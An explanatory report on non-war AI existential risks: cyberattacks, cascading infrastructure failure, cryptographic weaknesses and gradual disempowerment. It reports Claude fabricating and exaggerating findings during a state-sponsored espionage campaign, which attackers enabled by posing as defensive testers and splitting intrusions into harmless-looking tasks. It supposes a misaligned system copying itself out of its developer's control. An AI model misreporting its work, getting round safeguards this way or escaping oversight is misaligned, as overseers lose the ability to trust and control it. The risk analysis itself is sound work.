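# Existential risks from advanced AI other than war: cyberattack, climate, democracy and the economy

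## How could AI cause an existential catastrophe without a war?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Many of the ways researchers think artificial intelligence (AI) might cause one are less dramatic than the popular story of a machine that becomes conscious and turns on its makers. AI could help attackers bring down the computer networks that power and water supplies depend on. It could worsen climate change, help a small group end democratic control, or take over the work that gives ordinary people their economic power. Any of these would be a serious harm, but it is much harder to determine whether any could become an existential catastrophe.

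Cyberattacks belong to the subject even when one state launches them against another. Armed conflict does not.

### Catastrophes and existential catastrophes

Some of the scenarios assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The term goes back to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, and researchers still disagree about how to tell when a system has reached AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes scoring AI systems on ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes such standards on the grounds that human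 cognition is not general in the first place. The dispute matters little here, because a mediocre system that runs something important can do more damage than a far more capable one that is connected to nothing, and several of the routes to catastrophe don't require AGI.

A catastrophe, as distinct from an existential catastrophe, is very large-scale harm from which humanity may still recover. Thresholds vary. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order as examples. Covid-19 met that threshold without destroying humanity's long-term prospects.

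A catastrophe has to be far more severe to count as existential. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He includes cases where most of that potential is gone but a remote chance of recovery remains. Convergence Analysis, a research group that has collected the standard definitions, adds that such a catastrophe could unfold slowly or without anybody noticing.

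*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Hilary Greaves, 2023) explains why extinction alone is too narrow a definition of existential catastrophe. A pandemic might leave survivors who live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation, or a totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. People who worry about extinction generally worry about these outcomes for much the same reasons.

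### Three endpoints

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) analyzes how safeguards against AI could fail. It is the most detailed recent attempt to sort these outcomes, and it separates three endpoints.

**Extinction** means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A disaster could kill billions without causing extinction, because people live all over the planet, some of them depend very little on modern infrastructure, and survivors adapt. Anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction therefore needs to explain what would kill the people who survived the first disaster, and a blackout or a market crash would not obviously do that.

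**Irreversible collapse** leaves people alive but permanently unable to preserve or restore a viable civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki set no numerical threshold for it. They insist that severity is different from permanence, since societies could stay much reduced for centuries and still recover, and recovery would not have to reproduce today's institutions or technology.

**Permanent disempowerment** means that people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose for good any real influence over the course of civilisation. *What is existential security?* gives the third item on Ord's own list as an unrecoverable dystopia instead. The two overlap but are not the same, since a disempowered population might be healthy and rich. Under a permanent dictatorship, one person or a small group still has plenty of influence, and Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how influence must be spread among people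 for humanity to count as having it. It seems sensible to count such a regime as permanent disempowerment, because nearly everyone else has lost their say.

All three endpoints require permanence, which is hard to establish. "Lock-in" is the usual name for a state of affairs, such as a dictatorship, that becomes practically impossible to reverse. Greaves points out that someone who watched an AI-assisted takeover of the world could not know for certain that it would last. Similarly, if a society has not recovered from collapse after fifty years, that doesn't show that it never will. Anyone who claims the collapse is permanent has to explain what prevents recovery.

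### Risks and risk factors

Ord also distinguishes existential risks from risk factors, which make an existential catastrophe more likely, or weaken the ability to respond to one, without being existential catastrophes themselves. His standard example is a war between great powers. Such a war might well leave humanity's future intact, but it could push the countries involved to build or use weapons that would destroy it. The size of a risk factor is the amount by which total existential risk would fall if the factor disappeared.

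This is a useful idea for AI, because it allows a fairly ordinary system to matter. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, applied it to AI that already existed. They began with effects that other researchers had documented and traced each one to a known source of existential risk:

- Recommender systems on social media amplify anger and falsehood. A polarised legislature then struggles to pass laws against any large danger, and a misinformed public is less likely to cooperate in the next pandemic.
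- Face recognition and predictive policing give states more power over their citizens, which raises the chance of a stable repressive regime.
- Rivalry between states over AI draws money and attention away from other dangers. It also tempts developers to cut corners on safety, which would matter a great deal if they were building AGI.

The paper identifies tension between states as the most worrying effect because it bears on five of the six sources of risk in its diagram. It rightly calls such comparisons speculative. As a position paper, it does not estimate how much risk any link in the diagram contributes, and it mostly sets aside the ways AI could reduce the same dangers, so it cannot show that the net effect is bad. It does show that an argument about existential risk can start from present-day AI.

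Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's treatment of cybersecurity looks too narrow. They held that AI's effect on it matters for existential risk only through relations between states, for instance by giving attackers an advantage and so raising tension. That leaves out attacks that directly cause damage by taking down systems on which many others rely. Sienicki and Sienicki count this kind of attack as a broad pathway to catastrophe in its own right.

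### Misuse, accident, misalignment and structure

The routes also differ in who or what is at fault, and different faults call for different remedies. For years most analysts divided them into misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, and accidents, in which an AI system causes harm that neither the people responsible nor the system aimed at.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that dividing risks into misuse and accidents directs attention to the last step before the harm, such as a criminal's act or a machine's fault. They proposed a third perspective, structure, which covers the incentives and surroundings that made the harm likely. One of their examples is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent but disputed reading, its interlocking timetables forced states into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so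 helped cause the war, even though the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. They compare such cases to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep can be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

In early 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

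Structural harm arises from many actors' separate choices and incentives, with no single culprit or faulty system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test, under which harm is structural only if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. By that test the Uber crash was only partly structural, because one engineer might have saved a life if they had left the car's emergency braking enabled. Job losses across an economy fit better, because if one firm declines to automate, its competitors still will.

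The same paper, from Google DeepMind, adds misalignment. Broadly, an AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not want. Shah and colleagues use the term only when the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and they call the unknowing cases mistakes. For example, an AI system that runs a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. It would be misalignment if the system knew what would happen and did it anyway, against its developer's wishes.

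Real cases will mix these categories. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of its developer's control, which would involve both misalignment and misuse. Negligence is also hard to classify. One view in the discussion under the online post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* was that an unintended catastrophe caused by negligence should not count as an accident. Rohin Shah replied that people do assign blame for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for those involving its 737 MAX aircraft. In the sense defined above, an accident is a harm that nobody aimed at, though somebody may still be at fault for it.

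Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their safety plan, arguing that these often need new norms or institutions and are much harder for an AI developer to address. That is a reasonable division of labour, but it means that their technical plan for safe AGI doesn't cover the category that would include many harms to the economy, the climate and democracy.

### From first harm to permanent loss

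Whatever its cause, a harm has a long way to go before it becomes existential. Sienicki and Sienicki set out a chain that an argument about an AI disaster has to complete. With an attack on a power company as the example, it runs as follows:

1. A harmful process starts. Someone uses AI to break into the company's control systems.
2. It has real effects, and the lights go out.
3. The effects spread. Phones, payments, hospitals and food deliveries fail because they need electricity. Such a chain of failures, in which each failed system brings down others that depend on it, is a cascade.
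4. Nobody stops it in time. Backup supplies run out, or repair crews cannot coordinate.
5. The damage becomes a catastrophe on the scale of a civilisation.
6. Recovery fails, permanently, and humanity reaches at least one of the three endpoints.

This order is illustrative. Some steps may happen together, and some routes may start partway through the chain. The trouble can also begin gradually instead of with one dramatic event. In what researchers call accumulative risk, many smaller AI harms weaken society until a further shock causes collapse.

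Each step needs its own evidence because each depends on different facts. Tests of AI models provide evidence about the first step. The third depends on how real networks connect and what backups they have, and the sixth on what survivors would still have and know. Buldyrev and colleagues (2010) showed in mathematical models that networks that depend on each other can be more fragile than the same networks apart, which is good evidence that cascades can happen. Sienicki and Sienicki note that applying this result to an actual power grid would take data on that grid's dependencies and protections, and that even then the result would not show whether people could rebuild.

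The evidence is thinnest for the later steps. Past disasters have caused enormous losses without ending humanity or making recovery impossible. Aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance all developed rules and institutions to manage their hazards, and the same might happen with AI. Sienicki and Sienicki accept this as a substantial reason for caution about predictions of doom, but note that past adaptation does not guarantee that the next adaptation will come in time.

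The likelihood of all six steps happening depends much less on the number of steps than on whether the safeguards at each one would still work after earlier safeguards had failed. If, purely for illustration, each step had an even chance of happening once the previous ones had, the whole chain would have a probability of about 1.6%, which supports the sceptic. If each step had a 90% chance, the probability would be 53%. The steps can share causes, which makes later ones more likely once earlier ones have happened. For example, repair crews need phones and phones need power, so a failure that spreads widely is also harder to stop.

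Sienicki and Sienicki also write the total risk as a sum:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Here E is an existential catastrophe, C is a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints once C has happened. The equation only splits the risk into two terms and comes with no estimates of either. For example, with invented numbers, if C had a 10% chance of happening and Q were 95%, the first term would be 0.5%. If the second term were 1%, two thirds of the total risk would come from futures in which C never happened.

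### Permanent loss without a disaster

Disempowerment is the main thing that could fill that second term, and it involves a shorter chain of events. People and institutions hand important decisions to AI systems, and their own practical influence shrinks until they have no realistic way to get it back, which makes the loss permanent. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment when it happens step by step, as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state.

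Each decision to hand a person's work to an AI system might be sensible, because the system is faster, cheaper or more reliable. Together, though, such decisions could leave an organisation with nobody who can do the work without the system. Its authority over the system would then be only formal, even if it kept the legal right and the physical means to switch it off.

Sienicki and Sienicki accept that people constantly delegate decisions and take them back when unhappy with the results, and they do not count dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control as disempowerment. Fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions can all keep delegation reversible. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the third step, the loss of any realistic way back. Evidence that people rely on AI more each year does not establish that step. This loss may also be hard to see coming.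 The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Convergence Analysis quotes on a related scenario, thinks there may be no discrete point at which people agree that things have gone badly wrong.

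## How much does AI strengthen cyberattacks, and how much does it strengthen defence?

For a cyberattack to lead to an existential catastrophe, attackers must first get into important computers. Researchers have tested this step far more thoroughly than the later ones. In just over a year, AI models have gone from assisting skilled attackers to breaking into simulated company networks without help, in one case for about $50. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, so the net effect depends on who uses them first and how quickly repairs reach vulnerable machines.

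### The stages of an attack

Most serious intrusions go through roughly these stages:

1. The attacker chooses a target and surveys its computers and services.
2. They look for a weakness, such as a programming error (a vulnerability), a badly configured server or a stolen password.
3. They turn the weakness into access. If it is a programming error, this takes a piece of code called an exploit.
4. They move from the first computer to more valuable ones, collecting passwords on the way.
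5. They do what they came for. A spy copies data, a criminal might lock it and demand a ransom, and a saboteur tries to stop or damage whatever the computers control.

AI changes these stages unevenly. Surveying networks is tedious, and a person can only survey a few at once, so AI mostly adds speed and scale. Writing exploits used to take rare expertise, so AI mainly lowers the skill an attacker needs. When the aim is sabotage, the fifth stage probably changes least, because the attacker also has to know how equipment such as a pump or an electrical transformer behaves.

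### A spying campaign run largely by AI

In September 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, noticed a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

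The attackers split each intrusion into small technical jobs that looked harmless on their own, and handed them to many copies of Claude. They also claimed to work for security firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive testing. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as using stolen passwords or deciding which data to take. Claude did the rest, which Anthropic estimates was 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

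However, Claude often exaggerated its findings during the operation and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by the AI security company Irregular, treats the campaign as evidence that a model can make a skilled team more productive. Anthropic goes further and thinks less experienced groups might now be able to run attacks on this scale. The campaign supports only Irregular's claim, because the group behind it was already well resourced and professional.

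### How good the models have become

Tests provide better evidence about less skilled attackers. Forescout, a security company, tested 50 models in 2025 and found that 55% failed at basic vulnerability research and 93% failed to develop an exploit. In its 2026 tests, every model completed both vulnerability research tasks and half produced a simple exploit on their own, according to Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?*.

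The best-known jump in AI's cyber capabilities came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could secure important software before attackers had a similar model. Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the danger, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests and had been released without leading to a disaster.

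*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or had used tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

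The improvement at finding flaws is harder to establish. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and people who suddenly spend much more on looking for flaws will find more of them with almost any decent tool. The software library curl offers a cleaner comparison, because its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners over it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. That seems right, and it means that part of the danger existed before the announcement.

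Benchmarks like these mostly test one skill at a time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack on a company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial one. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used led to roughly the same further progress, and AISI found no point at which the gains stopped. An attacker who can pay for more computing power can therefore get further with a model than a test using less of it would suggest.

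Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's company network, which was small and weakly defended. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's December 2026 report on Zero Energy, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

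This was still easier than attacking a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start. The consultancy Booz Allen ran its own test on a defended network and judged the models by the network's logs instead of the models' own claims. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that even there, Claude Mythos took administrator control on every attempt once it had a stolen employee's login. Active defenders would presumably catch some of these attacks, but nobody has published a good estimate of how many.

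### From office networks to industrial equipment

To cut off the water supply, an attacker who has broken into a water company's email must still reach the separate systems that run pumps and valves, and then know what to do with them. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), this knowledge is the main barrier, because it usually takes years in the industry to acquire.

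Frenos, a security company, tested whether AI could supply it. As Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports, Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models in research it released in October 2026. In 2,520 of them the model received information about an industrial target and had to put together a complete plan for achieving a particular objective. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. The others were far behind:

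| Models | Share of plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Best three of the ten | about 90% |
| Three others that Frenos considered frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Anyone can download, run and modify open-weight models. Frenos did not name any of the ten models, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaker frontier models lacked the ability or, for example, refused to help. Frenos also sells security products to industrial operators, who will buy more if they are worried. More importantly, nobody carried out these plans against working equipment, where a plan can fail because its information is out of date or an operator notices something odd. On the other hand, Frenos used a fairly simple setup to guide the models, and its chief technology officer, Harry Thomas, thinks a better one would have raised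 their scores.

There is also some evidence from tests in which models carry out attacks. Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated industrial attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it when Epoch AI reviewed the results.

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into nine Mexican government bodies, including Monterrey's water utility, using Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. The security company Dragos found that the attacker had been looking for data to steal until they learned that the utility's network was connected to industrial equipment. Claude identified the industrial gateway as a valuable target, and the attacker then tried to get into the industrial side. Help Net Security takes this as a sign that the gap in knowledge is starting to close. The case suggests that an attacker who never planned to touch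 industrial equipment might now try, though it is not evidence that AI can wreck a water system.

### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Security analysts call the relative ease of attack and defence the offence-defence balance. AI doesn't obviously tip this balance either way, because attackers and defenders can use it to find the same flaws. Defenders also have some advantages. They can read their own source code and search it for flaws before they release the software, and an AI developer can give them a strong model months before anyone else gets it. AISI used several models to search its own live systems, found critical flaws that nobody had noticed, and fixed them. Working exploits help defenders too, because they prove that a suspected flaw is real, so people spend less time on false alarms.

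Attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders have to confirm it, write a patch to fix it, test the patch and install it on every affected machine. Publishing the patch can also show attackers where to look on machines that don't have it yet. Glasswing was an attempt to start this process early. OpenAI did something similar in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest capabilities at first.

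Open-weight models limit how long such a head start can last, because users can remove the models' safeguards and the developer can't recall a model once its weights are published. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI matched Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges. Moonshot published the model's weights in November 2026, five months after Mythos 5 appeared. This fits AISI's July estimate that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range, so the best closed models still have a real lead.

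Five months is enough time to fix a web browser that updates itself, but far too short for much industrial equipment. Many operators are short of staff and money, and Sabin notes that testing or upgrading a system can interrupt an essential service. Manufacturers no longer write patches for some old controllers, so operators have to replace them or disconnect them from other networks. Industrial systems can also malfunction when they receive unexpected traffic, so even a clumsy, failed attack could cause an outage. AI may therefore make well-maintained software safer while making the oldest infrastructure more dangerous to run.

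In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. Several of these companies have a commercial interest in the warning, because they sell both the models that create the problem and the security services that are supposed to solve it. Still, the warning fits the results from AISI, which doesn't sell models or security services.

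### Proving that software is secure

Patching is a race because testing finds only some of the flaws. Formal verification can avoid this race for some software. Someone writes a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property on all the inputs the proof covers, and a computer checks each step. Whoever writes the proof doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a wrong step fails the check. Writing these proofs is therefore a good task for AI models, even though they sometimes make things up.

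The main obstacle to verifying software has been the amount of expert labour it takes. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. AI models that write proofs could greatly reduce this labour, but people would still have to check that each proof establishes the right thing. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) argues that in cryptographic proofs a great deal depends on how the theorem is worded, and that judging the wording often takes a human expert.

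Even a correct proof rules out only particular kinds of failure under stated conditions. It does nothing about stolen passwords, badly configured servers or flaws that nobody thought to cover in the specification. It also doesn't help protect a controller from the 1990s whose code the operator has never seen. But unlike a patch, a proof can't be undone by better AI on the attacker's side. If proofs become cheap enough to cover most new software, the balance could move a long way towards defence over ten or twenty years.

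### Weaknesses in shared cryptography

Most software flaws affect one program, but a flaw in cryptography can affect thousands, because nearly everyone relies on the same few mathematical methods to keep data secret and check identities. When a browser connects to a bank, it uses a digital signature to confirm that the site is genuine and a cipher to scramble the traffic. Software makers also sign their updates, so anyone who could forge the signatures might pass off malicious code as an official update. A programmer who has used a sound method incorrectly can correct the mistake, but if the method itself is unsound, every system that uses it needs a replacement.

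Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported two results of this second kind. The first was a weakness in HAWK, a signature method that experts had reviewed for two years and that the US standards agency, NIST, was considering for future use. In about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that cut the expected work of breaking its smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The second was a way to speed up the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800. The weakened version has 7 rounds of scrambling instead of the real cipher's 10, and the attack on it is still completely impractical.

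Neither result endangered any system in use. HAWK was only a candidate, and the review exists to find flaws in candidates. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at finding such flaws, because the world is already replacing its old methods with post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. He said this would not hold if AI undermined all of the hard mathematical problems that cryptography depends on. Mythos Preview found the AES result in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it.

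By December, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, according to a joint statement from the companies (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. Both now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

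The US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies agreed that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". But in a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out. Both descriptions can be true if the attacks are still expensive or apply only in special cases. Outsiders can't check whether this is so because the companies haven't said which methods are affected.

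It is hard to decide how much to disclose about these weaknesses. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, the cryptographer Goldwasser (2026) supports caution about publishing discoveries that threaten systems in use, since people need time to replace them. But she argues against slowing the research itself, because rivals could make the same discoveries and no one can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her in their joint statement, published the day after her article. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as her article declares, but her argument doesn't depend on her authority, since two companies found these weaknesses separately and a third could as well. She says little about the drawback of delaying publication, which is that cryptographers trust a method because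 many independent people have tried to break it in public, and most of those people can't help judge the damage while the findings stay secret.

Post-quantum methods don't remove the underlying problem, because everyone will then share the new methods, and these can fail too, as HAWK shows. Otto (2026) suggests in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that a better measure of readiness is how easily an organisation can change methods. Old equipment is again the weak point. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the NSA warns even some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later.

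### What AI adds to the chance of a severe attack

A severe attack requires somebody who wants to carry it out, access to the right network, and the knowledge to do damage there. AI has made access much easier. The evidence that it supplies the knowledge is newer and weaker, consisting of plans, simulations and one attempt in Monterrey. AI gives few people a new reason to attack a power grid, but AI systems can now also do harm that no person intended. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

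Even a small increase in each attacker's chance of success can matter if there are many more attackers. If n groups each have an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. In a hypothetical case, 10 groups with a 0.1% chance each have about a 1% chance of at least one success. If AI increases the number of groups to 100 and doubles each one's chance, that rises to about 18%. Better defences would lower it, but nobody knows the real values well enough to say by how much.

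AI probably raises the chance of a severe cyberattack for at least the next few years, because attackers can use new capabilities within months and operators of old equipment will need much longer to respond. This could change in the longer run, particularly if verified software and replaceable cryptography become normal.

The formula also treats every attempt as independent, but systems that share a software library or a signature method share its flaws. Discovering one such flaw could let a group into many systems on the same day, and simultaneous attacks are much harder to contain than the same number spread over several years.

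## Could society recover if power, water and communications failed?

Society would almost certainly recover if power, water and communications failed for a few days in one region. It would probably recover even if they failed for months across a continent, although that could kill a very large number of people. Recovery depends heavily on how much equipment survives and whether anybody nearby still has power. AI could make failures spread further and make repairs by hand harder, but permanent damage would take much more than that.

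### How a failure spreads between networks

Computers control power stations, and those computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks that rely on each other in this way. Each power station needs one particular computer, and each computer needs one particular power station. If some power stations fail, the computers that need them stop. That cuts other computers off from the main part of their network, so they stop too, along with the power stations that need them. Failures keep spreading between the two networks until nothing more fails.

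In a mathematical model, a large random network with an average of four links per node collapses completely only once about 75% of its nodes have failed. For two such networks that depend on each other, the threshold is about 39%. At that threshold, the share of nodes still working drops suddenly from about 31% to almost none.

Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, illustrate the model with Italy, which had a nationwide blackout in September 2003. On a map of the Italian networks, the failure of a single power station eventually shuts down more than half the system. The remedy they describe is to give enough of the computers emergency power, so that the two networks depend on each other less and the collapse is gradual instead of sudden.

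In a real grid, unlike in this model, when a line fails its electricity shifts to other lines, and the next one to overload may be hundreds of miles away. The control computers can stop a cascade as well as spread it. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, used data from the Polish grid to simulate the random failure of 5% of its nodes. In two of the three versions of their model, more connections to a communications network made the grid more robust, because the control centre could spot overloaded lines and reduce supply or demand in time. Connections did harm only in the third version, where generators and customers lost power the moment their communications failed. So the danger comes mainly from equipment that can't keep running without its controller, and good engineering can avoid much of it.

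### A worked example

Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. One initial failure then leads to R more, those lead to R², and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

That gives an average of 2 failures at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9. At R = 1 the average has no limit, although a particular cascade may still stop on its own.

Dependence between networks can raise R even if neither network becomes less reliable internally. Suppose a power failure causes 0.5 further power failures on average, and a communications failure causes 0.5 further communications failures. If the networks are independent, one initial failure leads to an expected total of 2 failures, including the first. If every failure also causes 0.4 failures in the other network, each one causes 0.9 further failures, and the expected total rises to 10. *Estimating the Propagation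 of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) develops this calculation for several types of failure and estimates that R is below 1 for blackouts, so they eventually die out.

Most real cascades are tiny. *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2015) sorted 10,942 automatic line outages from 14 years of a North American utility's records into 6,687 cascades, 84% of which stopped at the first stage. The average was about 1.6 outages per cascade, which implies that R, the average number of further outages each outage causes, was at most about 0.4. But the records mostly cover ordinary days. R rises when lines are already near their limits and falls when operators disconnect some customers to relieve them.

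The formula also leaves out repairs, gives a minor power line the same weight as a nuclear power station, and assumes a single initial failure. If a faulty update stops 1,000 machines at once, the expected total is 1,000 times larger at the same R.

### What real outages have looked like

In December 2015, hackers cut off power to up to 225,000 customers in three areas of Ukraine. CFR's *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* describes the attack as the first confirmed cyber operation to take down energy infrastructure, attributes it to suspected Russian hackers and says the outage lasted up to six hours. According to Hunton's *NERC report highlights lessons learned from Ukraine electric utility cyber attack*, the hackers had started studying the control systems about six months earlier, and operators had to switch to manual control to restore power. Despite the hackers' preparation,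 the attack had little effect on the power system as a whole, according to E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), because the outage was short and reached few of the country's consumers.

The blackout of 28 April 2025 was much larger, cutting power to all of mainland Spain and Portugal, and involved no attack. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traces it to a combination of problems with controlling voltage. Voltage rose too high in Spain, so generators disconnected. Some of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more generators disconnected. Three large groups of generators disconnected between 12:32:57 and 12:33:17, and by 12:33:21 Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco.

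Spain and Portugal both had an automatic defence that disconnects customers in an emergency. It activated, but it couldn't stop a blackout caused by excessive voltage. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation. The blackout didn't spread to the rest of Europe, apart from a small part of southern France, which lost power very briefly.

A run of failures in November 2026 looked more like the start of something bigger:

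| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft 365, including email, worldwide | A hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
| 13 November | The US air traffic network, which stopped departures nationwide for nearly five hours | A router problem combined with trouble on a fibre-optic line |
| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and music service | An internal update |
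| 17 November | A classified network at the NSA | Maintenance, apparently to patch security flaws |

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence that these outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. Hackers breached a CIA system that month in a separate incident.

The air traffic failure was a real cascade within one network. L3Harris, the network's contractor, said that two types of router were incompatible, that a recent switch from copper wire to fibre made this worse, and that the system was overloaded with messages (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). Instability spread to 17 of the 22 centres that control planes between airports. The head of the Federal Aviation Administration instead blamed a badly installed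 router and a flaw in a fibre line (Associated Press, 2026, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*). On either account, the failure required two fairly ordinary faults to coincide.

AI's part in this was small and indirect. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations were hurrying to fix them. The US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some NSA systems didn't come back up as expected after this patching. Microsoft said AI had nothing to do with its own outage.

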